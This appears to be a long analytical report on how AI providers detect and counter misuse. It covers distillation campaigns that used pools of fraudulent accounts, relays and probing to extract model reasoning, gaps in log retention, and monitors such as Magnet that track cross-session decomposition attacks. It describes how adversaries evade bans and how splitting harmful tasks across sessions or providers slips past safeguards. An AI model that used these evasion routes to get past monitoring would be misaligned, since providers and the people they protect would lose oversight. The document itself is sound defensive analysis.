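A student model learns from patterns across many answers, so any single answer adds little. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a lab can train the student directly on the teacher's answers or have the teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

Distillers particularly want the teacher model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. Providers usually show only a summary of these steps. For *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI trained student models from the same base model on either exact reasoning or summaries. The students trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

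Distillers need a large volume of data, which helps the defender. Tens of thousands of similar prompts are conspicuous, and a distiller who loses access halfway through has only half the data. That may still be enough, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges (a request and its reply) than the campaigns against it collected.

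Distillers are also short of time, because providers keep replacing the models worth copying. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax, the lab redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a new product rather than to Anthropic's defences, but the switch shows how quickly the operators could change a large campaign.

### The campaigns from February to September 2026

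Providers had noticed distillation well before they published detailed figures. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security team saw accounts possibly linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that the two companies blocked the accounts. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

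Anthropic's first disclosure, on 23 February, was much larger. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures for each lab and daily averages calculated from them. The February totals have no dates.

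| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
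| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

DeepSeek's figure is about 80 times higher in the September report, but its activity may not have grown that much. Anthropic may have become better at linking accounts. The totals may also include requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed to Claude on behalf of their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

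The seventh lab, SenseTime, has no total because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Banning SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped these purchases. Anthropic could still see some of SenseTime's work, because the lab used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic infers that it was meant to collect customers' exchanges for training.

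Alibaba's campaign is the clearest example of move and countermove. It ran through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second.

The speed of the switch suggests that Alibaba, or the proxy services supplying it, had prepared for a ban. The switch also shows that whatever Anthropic used to identify the first pool had not led it to ban the second. Anthropic could have waited until it had mapped both, but at its average rate, Alibaba would have collected more than 11 million exchanges in each week of waiting. A sudden switch can also help the defender, because traffic that stops in one group of accounts and starts in another is evidence that the same operator controls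 both.

OpenAI faced a faster campaign that summer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the following sequence:

- 1 July: low-level activity began, then gradually increased.
- 24 and 25 July: 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern.
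- 28 July: the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI fully disrupted the operation.

The number of users almost quadrupled in the last three days. Facebook's engineers recommended acting early on imperfect evidence against this kind of explosive growth. The campaign lasted about four weeks from its first known activity, but OpenAI's dates don't show when the company realised the quiet early prompts were part of it. OpenAI is also unsure whether all the activity was related.

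### High totals from quiet accounts

Many of the accounts in these campaigns sent few requests. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over two days. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days, but spread them over 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day each.

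Accounts in other campaigns were busier. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Over that period, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of Zhipu's operation, or about 280 per account per day. Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 800 a day at the campaign's peak. Even these rates might not stand out from those of a developer who runs coding agents all day, and an operator may have divided the work unevenly among accounts, which the averages don't show.

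The campaigns were therefore widely spread but not slow. Moonshot's relay network carried about 30,000 requests a day. At that pace, 23 million exchanges would have taken more than two years, by which time the model Moonshot was copying would have been obsolete. A lab in this position has a strong reason to add accounts or use each one more heavily rather than wait.

Xiaomi saved conversations between its own models and their users, then replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model, and later extended it, partly to gather this material. Most of the activity against Claude began just as the trial was ending. If the trial was preparation, it went on for months where a monitor at Anthropic could not have detected it.

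Replayed and relayed conversations are also harder to recognise from their content. In February, Anthropic described a hallmark of distillation as repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of capabilities. Moonshot and DeepSeek later forwarded requests that real customers had written for their own purposes. These customers often did not know that Claude would answer, and DeepSeek chose some of them by checking whether they were using outside coding tools. Because the requests came from ordinary work, each could look legitimate, so a monitor had to rely more on where the requests came from and how the accounts behaved together.

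### Testing before a larger campaign

One lab, which Anthropic does not name, tested Claude's defences with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to obtain Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab then used those techniques in a larger campaign.

This is the best direct evidence of a separate probing phase against an AI provider. The lab's probing resembles the Instagram services' tests of a blocking threshold, but the lab was looking for types of request that worked rather than a safe level of activity. In Lowd and Meek's theory, an attacker can likewise find an input that passes without learning how the whole classifier works.

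The lab could discard every technique that failed, so the share of the 12,000 requests that succeeded would badly underestimate the next campaign's success rate. A static evaluation that reports only an average has the same weakness. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports internal tests in which six AI attackers tried to obtain protected reasoning. Their success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even after this large improvement, if 12,000 different attempts each had a 0.2% chance, about 24 would succeed, and one reliable technique could be enough to start a campaign.

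The test requests could also warn the provider, which could then ban the accounts or close the gaps that the successful attempts revealed before the lab exploited them at scale. Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the test before the larger campaign or reconstructed it afterwards, so it is unclear how useful the warning was.

### What the providers changed

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against its accounts together, instead of banning them one by one. It starts by looking for metadata and irregular activity that suggest an account belongs to a proxy network. OpenAI also bans whole networks at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI removes thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that the number has risen markedly since the summer.

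Banning accounts one at a time had accomplished little. In February, Anthropic described networks that replaced each banned account with a new one, which according to Just Security took hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Acting on a group of accounts removes more capacity at once and, as the pooling calculation showed, lets a provider use evidence that would be too weak on any one account.

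A proxy network may serve several organisations. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and other networks mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The provider therefore has to establish who supplied an account and who sent each request. Banning the supplier's whole network would stop the distillation through it, but could also cut off people who had no part in the campaign.

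Anthropic uses dedicated classifiers to look for attempts to extract a model's capabilities or reasoning, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. It also uses tools to look for coordination among accounts. If it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts involved.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It had earlier tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Quiet accounts also have an advantage here, because an account that shows no sign of abuse may never be checked. Anthropic does not report how many accounts fail or how often an operator passes with a false identity.

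Providers have also made the outputs less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a stolen transcript contains less for a student model to learn from. Google says its real-time defences can reduce the performance of such a model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, a joint advisory from the three US agencies recommends that providers make targeted changes to responses when they suspect distillation.

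Such changes can work even when the provider hasn't found every account. A lab might discover a covert change only after spending money on training. Covert changes pose the same risk to wrongly suspected customers as other hidden responses, whereas summaries apply to all customers alike.

O’Shei objects to summaries because customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a faulty process run for longer. This objection is strongest for companies that let agents take consequential actions. A provider could offer verified customers more detail, but those accounts would be more valuable to steal or resell.

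Distillers responded to the summaries by looking for ways to recover the full reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek succeeded for a time. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that its July attackers exploited, and Anthropic added another restriction with Fable 5.1. Such a fix applies to every account, including those the provider has not linked to anyone. OpenAI warned that other companies' models had the same flaw, and it shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Without such sharing, distillers could respond to a fix at one company by moving to another.

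### Zhipu's move to less guarded models

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, moved in this way. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it wanted cybersecurity training data, so its researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to build hacking challenges for American models to solve. They first targeted Claude Fable, but its cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results, and the researchers eventually gave up.

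They then switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. This is better evidence of displacement than a drop in traffic after a defensive change, which could have many other causes. It is still only one case, and it was reported by Anthropic, whose own safeguards it makes look effective.

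The safeguards deterred Zhipu from using Fable but didn't stop the project. They may have made the project less valuable if the replacement was a worse teacher model, though the replacement was another major company's leading model and probably not much worse. Anthropic could still see some of the displaced work because Zhipu used Opus for grading.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access probably helped, since a lab could not get access by registering thousands of accounts. Applying the same restriction to every capable model would exclude many legitimate customers.

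### How strong the attributions are

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. According to PC Gamer, its embassy called an April 2026 White House claim of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander". On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published their advisory, which named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique.

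Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself. It objects to false identities, stolen credentials and breaches of its terms. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places the February accusations in a longer debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. That debate matters for deciding what the law should forbid, but a monitor can detect coordinated accounts whether or not the debate is settled.

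Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It reports that for the February cases it compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's product plans. Outsiders cannot examine the records behind these claims.

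OpenAI has given less support for its July claim that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson, who writes for CyberScoop, points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for this. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic's finding that Moonshot was seeking Claude's reasoning in the same months makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, although the two companies share intelligence and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

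Both companies also have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the labs they accuse. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation. These interests are a reason to want outside checks, but they don't make the evidence false. The evidence that large coordinated campaigns exist is stronger than the evidence about which lab was behind each one. Anthropic's observations of how a group of accounts reacted to bans would still be useful if it named the wrong sponsor, but if it grouped unrelated accounts together, the totals and the apparent reactions would both be wrong.

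## What banned-account data shows and what providers cannot see

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture than case studies do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### A year of banned accounts

Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. For each one, the team summarized the activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as stealing credentials, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. The team recorded 13,873 actions, covering every tactic and 482 techniques.

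The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Adding these components, instead of multiplying them as risk formulas often do, means that a zero in one doesn't make the total zero. An account therefore stays visible when, for example, someone has built working malware but investigators know of no victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

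The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods, but activity shifted slightly from preparation, such as writing malware, towards work inside networks the attackers had already entered.

Technical skill predicted risk weakly. It had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk, so each explains less than 8% of the variation. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run largely by AI agents, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because of how it chained techniques together, which ATT&CK has no codes for.

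The best predictor was lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This result may be partly circular, because the score weights such techniques heavily. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before measuring the correlation between the two, but they don't report doing the same for lateral movement.

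### Why the sample can't measure patience

Selection bias arises when the way a sample is chosen makes it unlike the population. This study included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to code. Suppose half of all abusive accounts are loud and half are quiet, and a provider catches 80% of the loud ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Quiet accounts would make up only 6% of those caught. The requirement for detail would reduce this share further, because quiet accounts can leave little to code. The ScopeCreep malware developer, for example, abandoned each account after one conversation.

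Better detection can also look like a change in behaviour. If the provider in this example started catching 20% of the quiet accounts, their share of the bans would rise from 6% to 20%, even though nobody had changed tactics. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better over the year at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement, so some of the rise is probably real, but the study can't separate the two causes.

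Selection could also have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. If Anthropic notices an account when either the user's skill or the harm stands out, the sample will be missing accounts that are low on both. Skill and harm will then appear less closely related in the sample than they are among all abusive accounts.

The study also treats each account as one actor. A study of this kind would count the Bangladeshi fake-news operator with 29 accounts as 29 actors, and a reseller's relay with a dozen customers as one. Guru and colleagues don't report how long each account was active before its ban, or whether its user came back. The most common tactic in the data, "defense evasion", appeared in 84.4% of accounts, but ATT&CK uses this term for evading the victim's defences rather than the AI provider's.

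The highest-risk actors often looked ordinary in the type and volume of techniques they used, so a monitor that relied on volume would have ranked many of them too low. However, this finding covers only actors Anthropic caught.

### How a provider could count what it misses

A provider could track the operators it bans and report how many return, how soon, and how it recognised them. This would measure persistence directly, at least for operators who keep some recognisable habits. The provider could not distinguish operators who change everything from those who have given up.

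Providers could estimate time to detection with retrospective searches. Whenever a provider discovers a new sign of misuse, it could search its stored logs for earlier examples and measure how long each had gone unnoticed. But if the logs go back only 30 days, the search can't find a longer delay, so short retention would make the monitor look faster than it is.

A provider can roughly estimate the total number of abusive operators by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose a classifier finds 200, outside tips lead to 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The classifier caught a fifth of the operators found through tips, which suggests that it caught about a fifth of all abusive operators and that the total is about 1,000. The estimate will be too low if the same careful operators avoid both methods.

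Planted test accounts avoid this problem because the provider knows which accounts are malicious. Its testers could imitate patient misuse on the live service for months without telling the people who run the monitors. If the monitors caught 45 of 60 such accounts, estimated recall for those tactics would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The estimate would apply only to tactics the testers thought of, but a study of banned accounts can't estimate recall for any tactic.

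### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Ban totals are also a flawed measure of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and ten times as many in the first half of 2026, when a larger share of appeals succeeded.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
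| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The periods may not be fully comparable. Anthropic's description for the first half of 2025 covered only enforcement of its Usage Policy, while its description for the next period also covered terms of service and rules on supported regions. But the wording was the same for the last two periods, when bans rose eightfold and successful appeals twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to reverse bans, or banned a different mix of people.

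If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 (0.4%) of the bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. A provider could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

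Other providers publish less. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 but no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI also files data on enforcement and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the data count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content, so they don't give a clean count of bans. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, has a link for appealing suspensions but no figures.

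For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed directly to them. Many of those decisions were about individual posts, so Anthropic's lower rate doesn't show that its bans are more accurate. Independent review is also difficult. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms in Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed in the vast majority of account-suspension cases.

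Account linking can make mistakes that users find hard to contest. In November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had suddenly closed their accounts. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one user who was told that their account was linked to another one OpenAI had closed. The user denied ever having another account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had closed or why, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called the reports unverified.

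Some bans are confirmed mistakes. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored access to users it had incorrectly suspended, resolving the incident in less than three hours, according to a copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). A security researcher banned for "Cyber Abuse" waited 11 days before OpenAI apologised and restored the account, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). A wrongful ban does less harm if the user can still retrieve their work. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that consumer subscribers banned under the Usage Policy can log in to export their data, but several of the OpenAI users complained that they had lost access to theirs.

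### How long providers keep prompts

How well a provider can investigate misuse or correct a mistake depends on what data it has kept. The table gives the main retention rules as of late 2026, from documentation by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The figure for the Gemini app comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

| Service | What is kept | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
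| OpenAI's API | Prompts and outputs, usually up to 30 days | Approved customers |
| Claude Fable models | Prompts and outputs, at least 30 days | Eligible businesses, temporarily |
| Gemini API | Prompts and outputs, 55 days | No exemption listed |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Claude Fable and recent GPT models on Google Cloud | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Approved projects |
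| Gemini app | Conversations, 18 months by default | Users who shorten the period or turn storage off |

Consumer accounts can leave longer records, but their users have some control over them. Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* reports that OpenAI removes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, though a broad exception lets the company keep data for cause. In March 2025, Google kept Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even if the user had turned off storage, and for up to three years if human reviewers had examined them.

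Zero data retention creates the largest gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for customers with this arrangement judge each interaction individually. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement from a customer to investigate severe risks, but its documentation promises written notice first, so a malicious customer would know before OpenAI began retaining their data.

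Anthropic took a stricter approach in June 2026, when it ended zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, a pattern visible only when the requests are analysed together. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports businesses' objections that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company now offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their internal applications while it introduces a replacement.

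### Monitoring data that the provider can't read

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Under OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

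Both systems should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen would get an alert, could read its own logs and would have good reason to act. The systems work less well when the customer is the adversary, because the alert goes to the suspect. OpenAI can still close the account based on its limited signal, but its staff can't read the evidence first unless the customer shares it. Customers can share evidence to support an appeal, but a dishonest customer can refuse or select harmless excerpts.

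Eligibility rules reduce this risk, since a large bank is an unlikely front for an attacker. But the biology platform's researchers reached Claude through partner services that had zero data retention, so checking the direct customer may reveal little about the people using its service. Linking misuse across several customers could also be harder if each customer keeps its own logs.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

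### Activity that no single provider sees

Even complete logs cover only one company's service, and companies increasingly sell each other's models. Google Cloud offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that Google keeps the safety logs for OpenAI's models there, and that a customer's zero-retention approval with OpenAI doesn't carry over. Someone who used the same GPT model through both OpenAI and Google Cloud would therefore leave records with two companies. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google requires customers to let it share the data with Anthropic, which closes this gap.

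Competing providers don't have to share evidence, so when an actor divides work between their models, each provider accumulates evidence from only part of the campaign. In the CUSUM model, splitting one campaign equally between two providers that don't exchange evidence has the same effect as using two unlinked accounts, so the amount of harm that can stay below the threshold doubles.

The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that no provider monitors. There is no account to ban, and the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Hosted services can still deter or detect people who need a capability that open models lack, but that group will shrink as open models improve.

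### What better visibility would cost

In the CUSUM model, extending retention from 30 days to 90 would cut the harm that can go undetected in 360 days from about 345 units to about 200. But the customers' objections are serious. Law firms and drug companies handle records that outsiders may not be allowed to read, and a breach would do more damage if more prompts were stored.

A provider could keep the suspicion scores for longer than the prompts. CUSUM needs only the running total, so this would preserve much of the benefit while storing far less sensitive data. The provider could no longer rescore old activity with a better classifier or search it for newly discovered signs of misuse. A customer flagged partly because of a deleted prompt would also struggle to prove the score wrong. Long-lived scores therefore seem a reasonable basis for closer monitoring but a poor one for a permanent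 ban.

Identity checks limit undetected harm by reducing the number of unlinked accounts an adversary can run. Around early November 2026, OpenAI started limiting how many paid accounts can use the same device or payment card, according to 机器之心. Such limits are less intrusive than asking for a passport, but they can also affect families and colleagues who share a computer. Stronger checks exclude people without accepted documents and expose those with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. They also don't stop adversaries from using stolen keys.

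Trusted-access programmes apply the strongest checks only to people who want sensitive capabilities. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend computer systems continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block because the same techniques are useful to attackers. Such programmes can require users to accept monitoring. On Google Cloud, some Claude models are fully logged only when a customer uses them within this programme. This seems fairer than logging everyone, if independent researchers and small organisations can join as easily as large companies.

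Verification doesn't prevent mistaken bans, either. 凤凰网 reports that one of the users whose accounts OpenAI closed in November said they belonged to its cybersecurity access programme and logged in with a physical security key. The user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban, but OpenAI didn't confirm this.

Sharing information between companies is the only one of these measures that addresses activity split among providers. Anthropic gives technical indicators and investigative findings to partners in government and industry, and this kind of sharing has already helped companies recognise operators who moved from one service to another. But a wrongly linked user could lose access to several services at once, without knowing which company made the mistake or where to appeal. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing evidence, such as the addresses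 of a relay network, rather than lists of people to ban. Each company would then have to find misuse on its own service before closing an account, which would be slower but would prevent one company's error from spreading to the others.

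## Experiments with monitors that remember one user's history

A provider with complete logs still needs a way to recognise a slow campaign in them. Researchers first worked on this problem with image classifiers. An attacker who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its labels often submits a long series of slightly altered copies of one picture, looking for a copy that the classifier gets wrong. The series looks suspicious even though no single copy does.

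Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. Their detector flags a new picture if it is too similar, on average, to its closest matches in that history. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it. The provider cancels the account at each detection, so they judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker would learn less from the ban. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later showed that adaptive attacks greatly weakened this defence and several successors.

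Similarity is less useful against decomposition, because the parts of a harmful project can look nothing alike. The monitor needs another way to link them.

### Dividing a task among sessions

Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, in *Magnet*, first measured how much an attacker gains by using separate sessions. They used expert-written plans that divided two harms, phishing and an incendiary weapon, into steps. An attacker model gave the steps to nine language models in three ways: all in one prompt, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a new session. They ran each combination of harm, model and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A judge model checked how much of the finished product the attacker had obtained and counted half or more as a success.

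The attacker succeeded in 18.7% of runs with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Refusals also caused a smaller share of the failures when the steps were in separate sessions, which fits the explanation that a model recognises the purpose more easily when it can see all the steps. Dividing the task made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, however. Half of a product may be well short of a working one, so the success rates measure substantial help rather than finished attacks.

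Two harms are a narrow basis for a general claim, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to split each of 600 harmful goals from several fields into five neutral-sounding questions. Across eight models, about 90% of the answers contained no full or partial refusal.

### An inventory of capabilities

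Isak and Dressman's monitor, also called Magnet, records what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each harm requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies, but not the user's prompts, and marks which components the replies supplied. These marks form a binary vector, with a one or zero for each component.

Magnet combines the vectors with a logical OR, so the account's inventory includes every component that any session has supplied. It flags the account when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components of any listed harm.

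Suppose a harm has five components, A to E, and the provider flags any account that holds three.

| Session | Components supplied | Session vector | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | None | 00000 | 10000 |
| 3 | C | 00100 | 10100 |
| 4 | A again | 10000 | 10100 |
| 5 | D | 00010 | 10110 |

Magnet flags the account after session 5, although no session supplied more than one component. Session 2 didn't weaken the evidence, and the repetition in session 4 didn't strengthen it. The user already has three components by then, but the provider may still be able to withhold B and E.

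Under Magnet's rule, the time between sessions makes no difference. An adversary who spreads the five sessions over a year reaches the threshold at the same component as one who finishes them in an afternoon. In the CUSUM model, by contrast, slowing down helps the adversary.

A monitor that keeps a user's full history also accumulates mistakes. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each component in 0.1% of ordinary sessions, and its errors are independent. A customer with 100 sessions would then have a 0.7% chance of accumulating at least three components by mistake, and a customer with 1,000 sessions would have a 74% chance. The provider could let old components expire, but patient adversaries would then regain their advantage.

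Honest customers also collect components even when the monitor makes no errors. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a study of how attackers combine answers from well-behaved models, notes that technical detail is expected to accumulate in legitimate engineering. Many components, such as login forms, have common uses, and a developer might collect several within a week. The experts who write the catalogue can reduce this problem by choosing components that are rare in ordinary work, if the harm has any such components.

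A provider could delete the prompts and keep the inventory, as it could with a CUSUM total, but the inventory would cover only harms that experts had listed before the deletion.

### How Magnet performed

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 user histories. One judged each session separately. The other compressed the user's history to the 20 messages that most resembled the listed harms and judged those together. All three used the same language model. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Magnet's precision is calculated from its other two figures.

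| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Monitors that kept either an inventory or a compressed history caught far more attacks than monitors that judged each session separately, with little loss of precision. The evidence that an inventory is better than a compressed history is weak, because if half the histories were attacks, the difference in recall is about five attacks.

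The choice of benign histories may also have helped Magnet. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but others were failed attack attempts. A failed attempt supplies few components, so Magnet would usually not flag it, and the test would count that as correct. If another monitor recognised the attempt and flagged it, the test would count that as a false alarm, even though a provider would want to know about the attempt.

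With equal numbers of attacks and benign histories, the figures imply that Magnet flagged about 3.6% of the benign histories. That is far too many for a service where almost every account is legitimate. Some of those flags may have been for failed attacks, so the rate for honest customers could be lower. It could also be higher for customers with long histories, which the published results don't report separately.

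Isak and Dressman ran two further tests of how well the monitors coped with a cluttered history. When they added more and more benign sessions to the attacks, the performance of all three monitors stayed fairly stable, although they argue in their introduction that benign sessions drown out the signal in a compressed history.

The other test repeated the messages from one attack session up to 25 times, which could crowd other evidence out of the compressed history. The compressed-history monitor's recall on 100 attacks varied between 59% and 71% with up to 15 copies, then fell to 44% with 20 copies and 43% with 25. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%. Repeating a session cannot remove anything from Magnet's inventory, so the variation in its recall probably comes from the language model that marks the components. Variation this large also suggests that small differences between the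 monitors are mostly noise.

### Intent against capability

Isak and Dressman track capability because they think intent is too easy to disguise. A user can give an innocent reason for almost any request, but that reason doesn't change whether the reply contains a component.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) argues that monitors should read the prompts. The attacker's goal shapes the prompts, the prompts shape what the model does, and the model's actions leave traces in the logs. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any. Prompts also arrive before any harm has happened.

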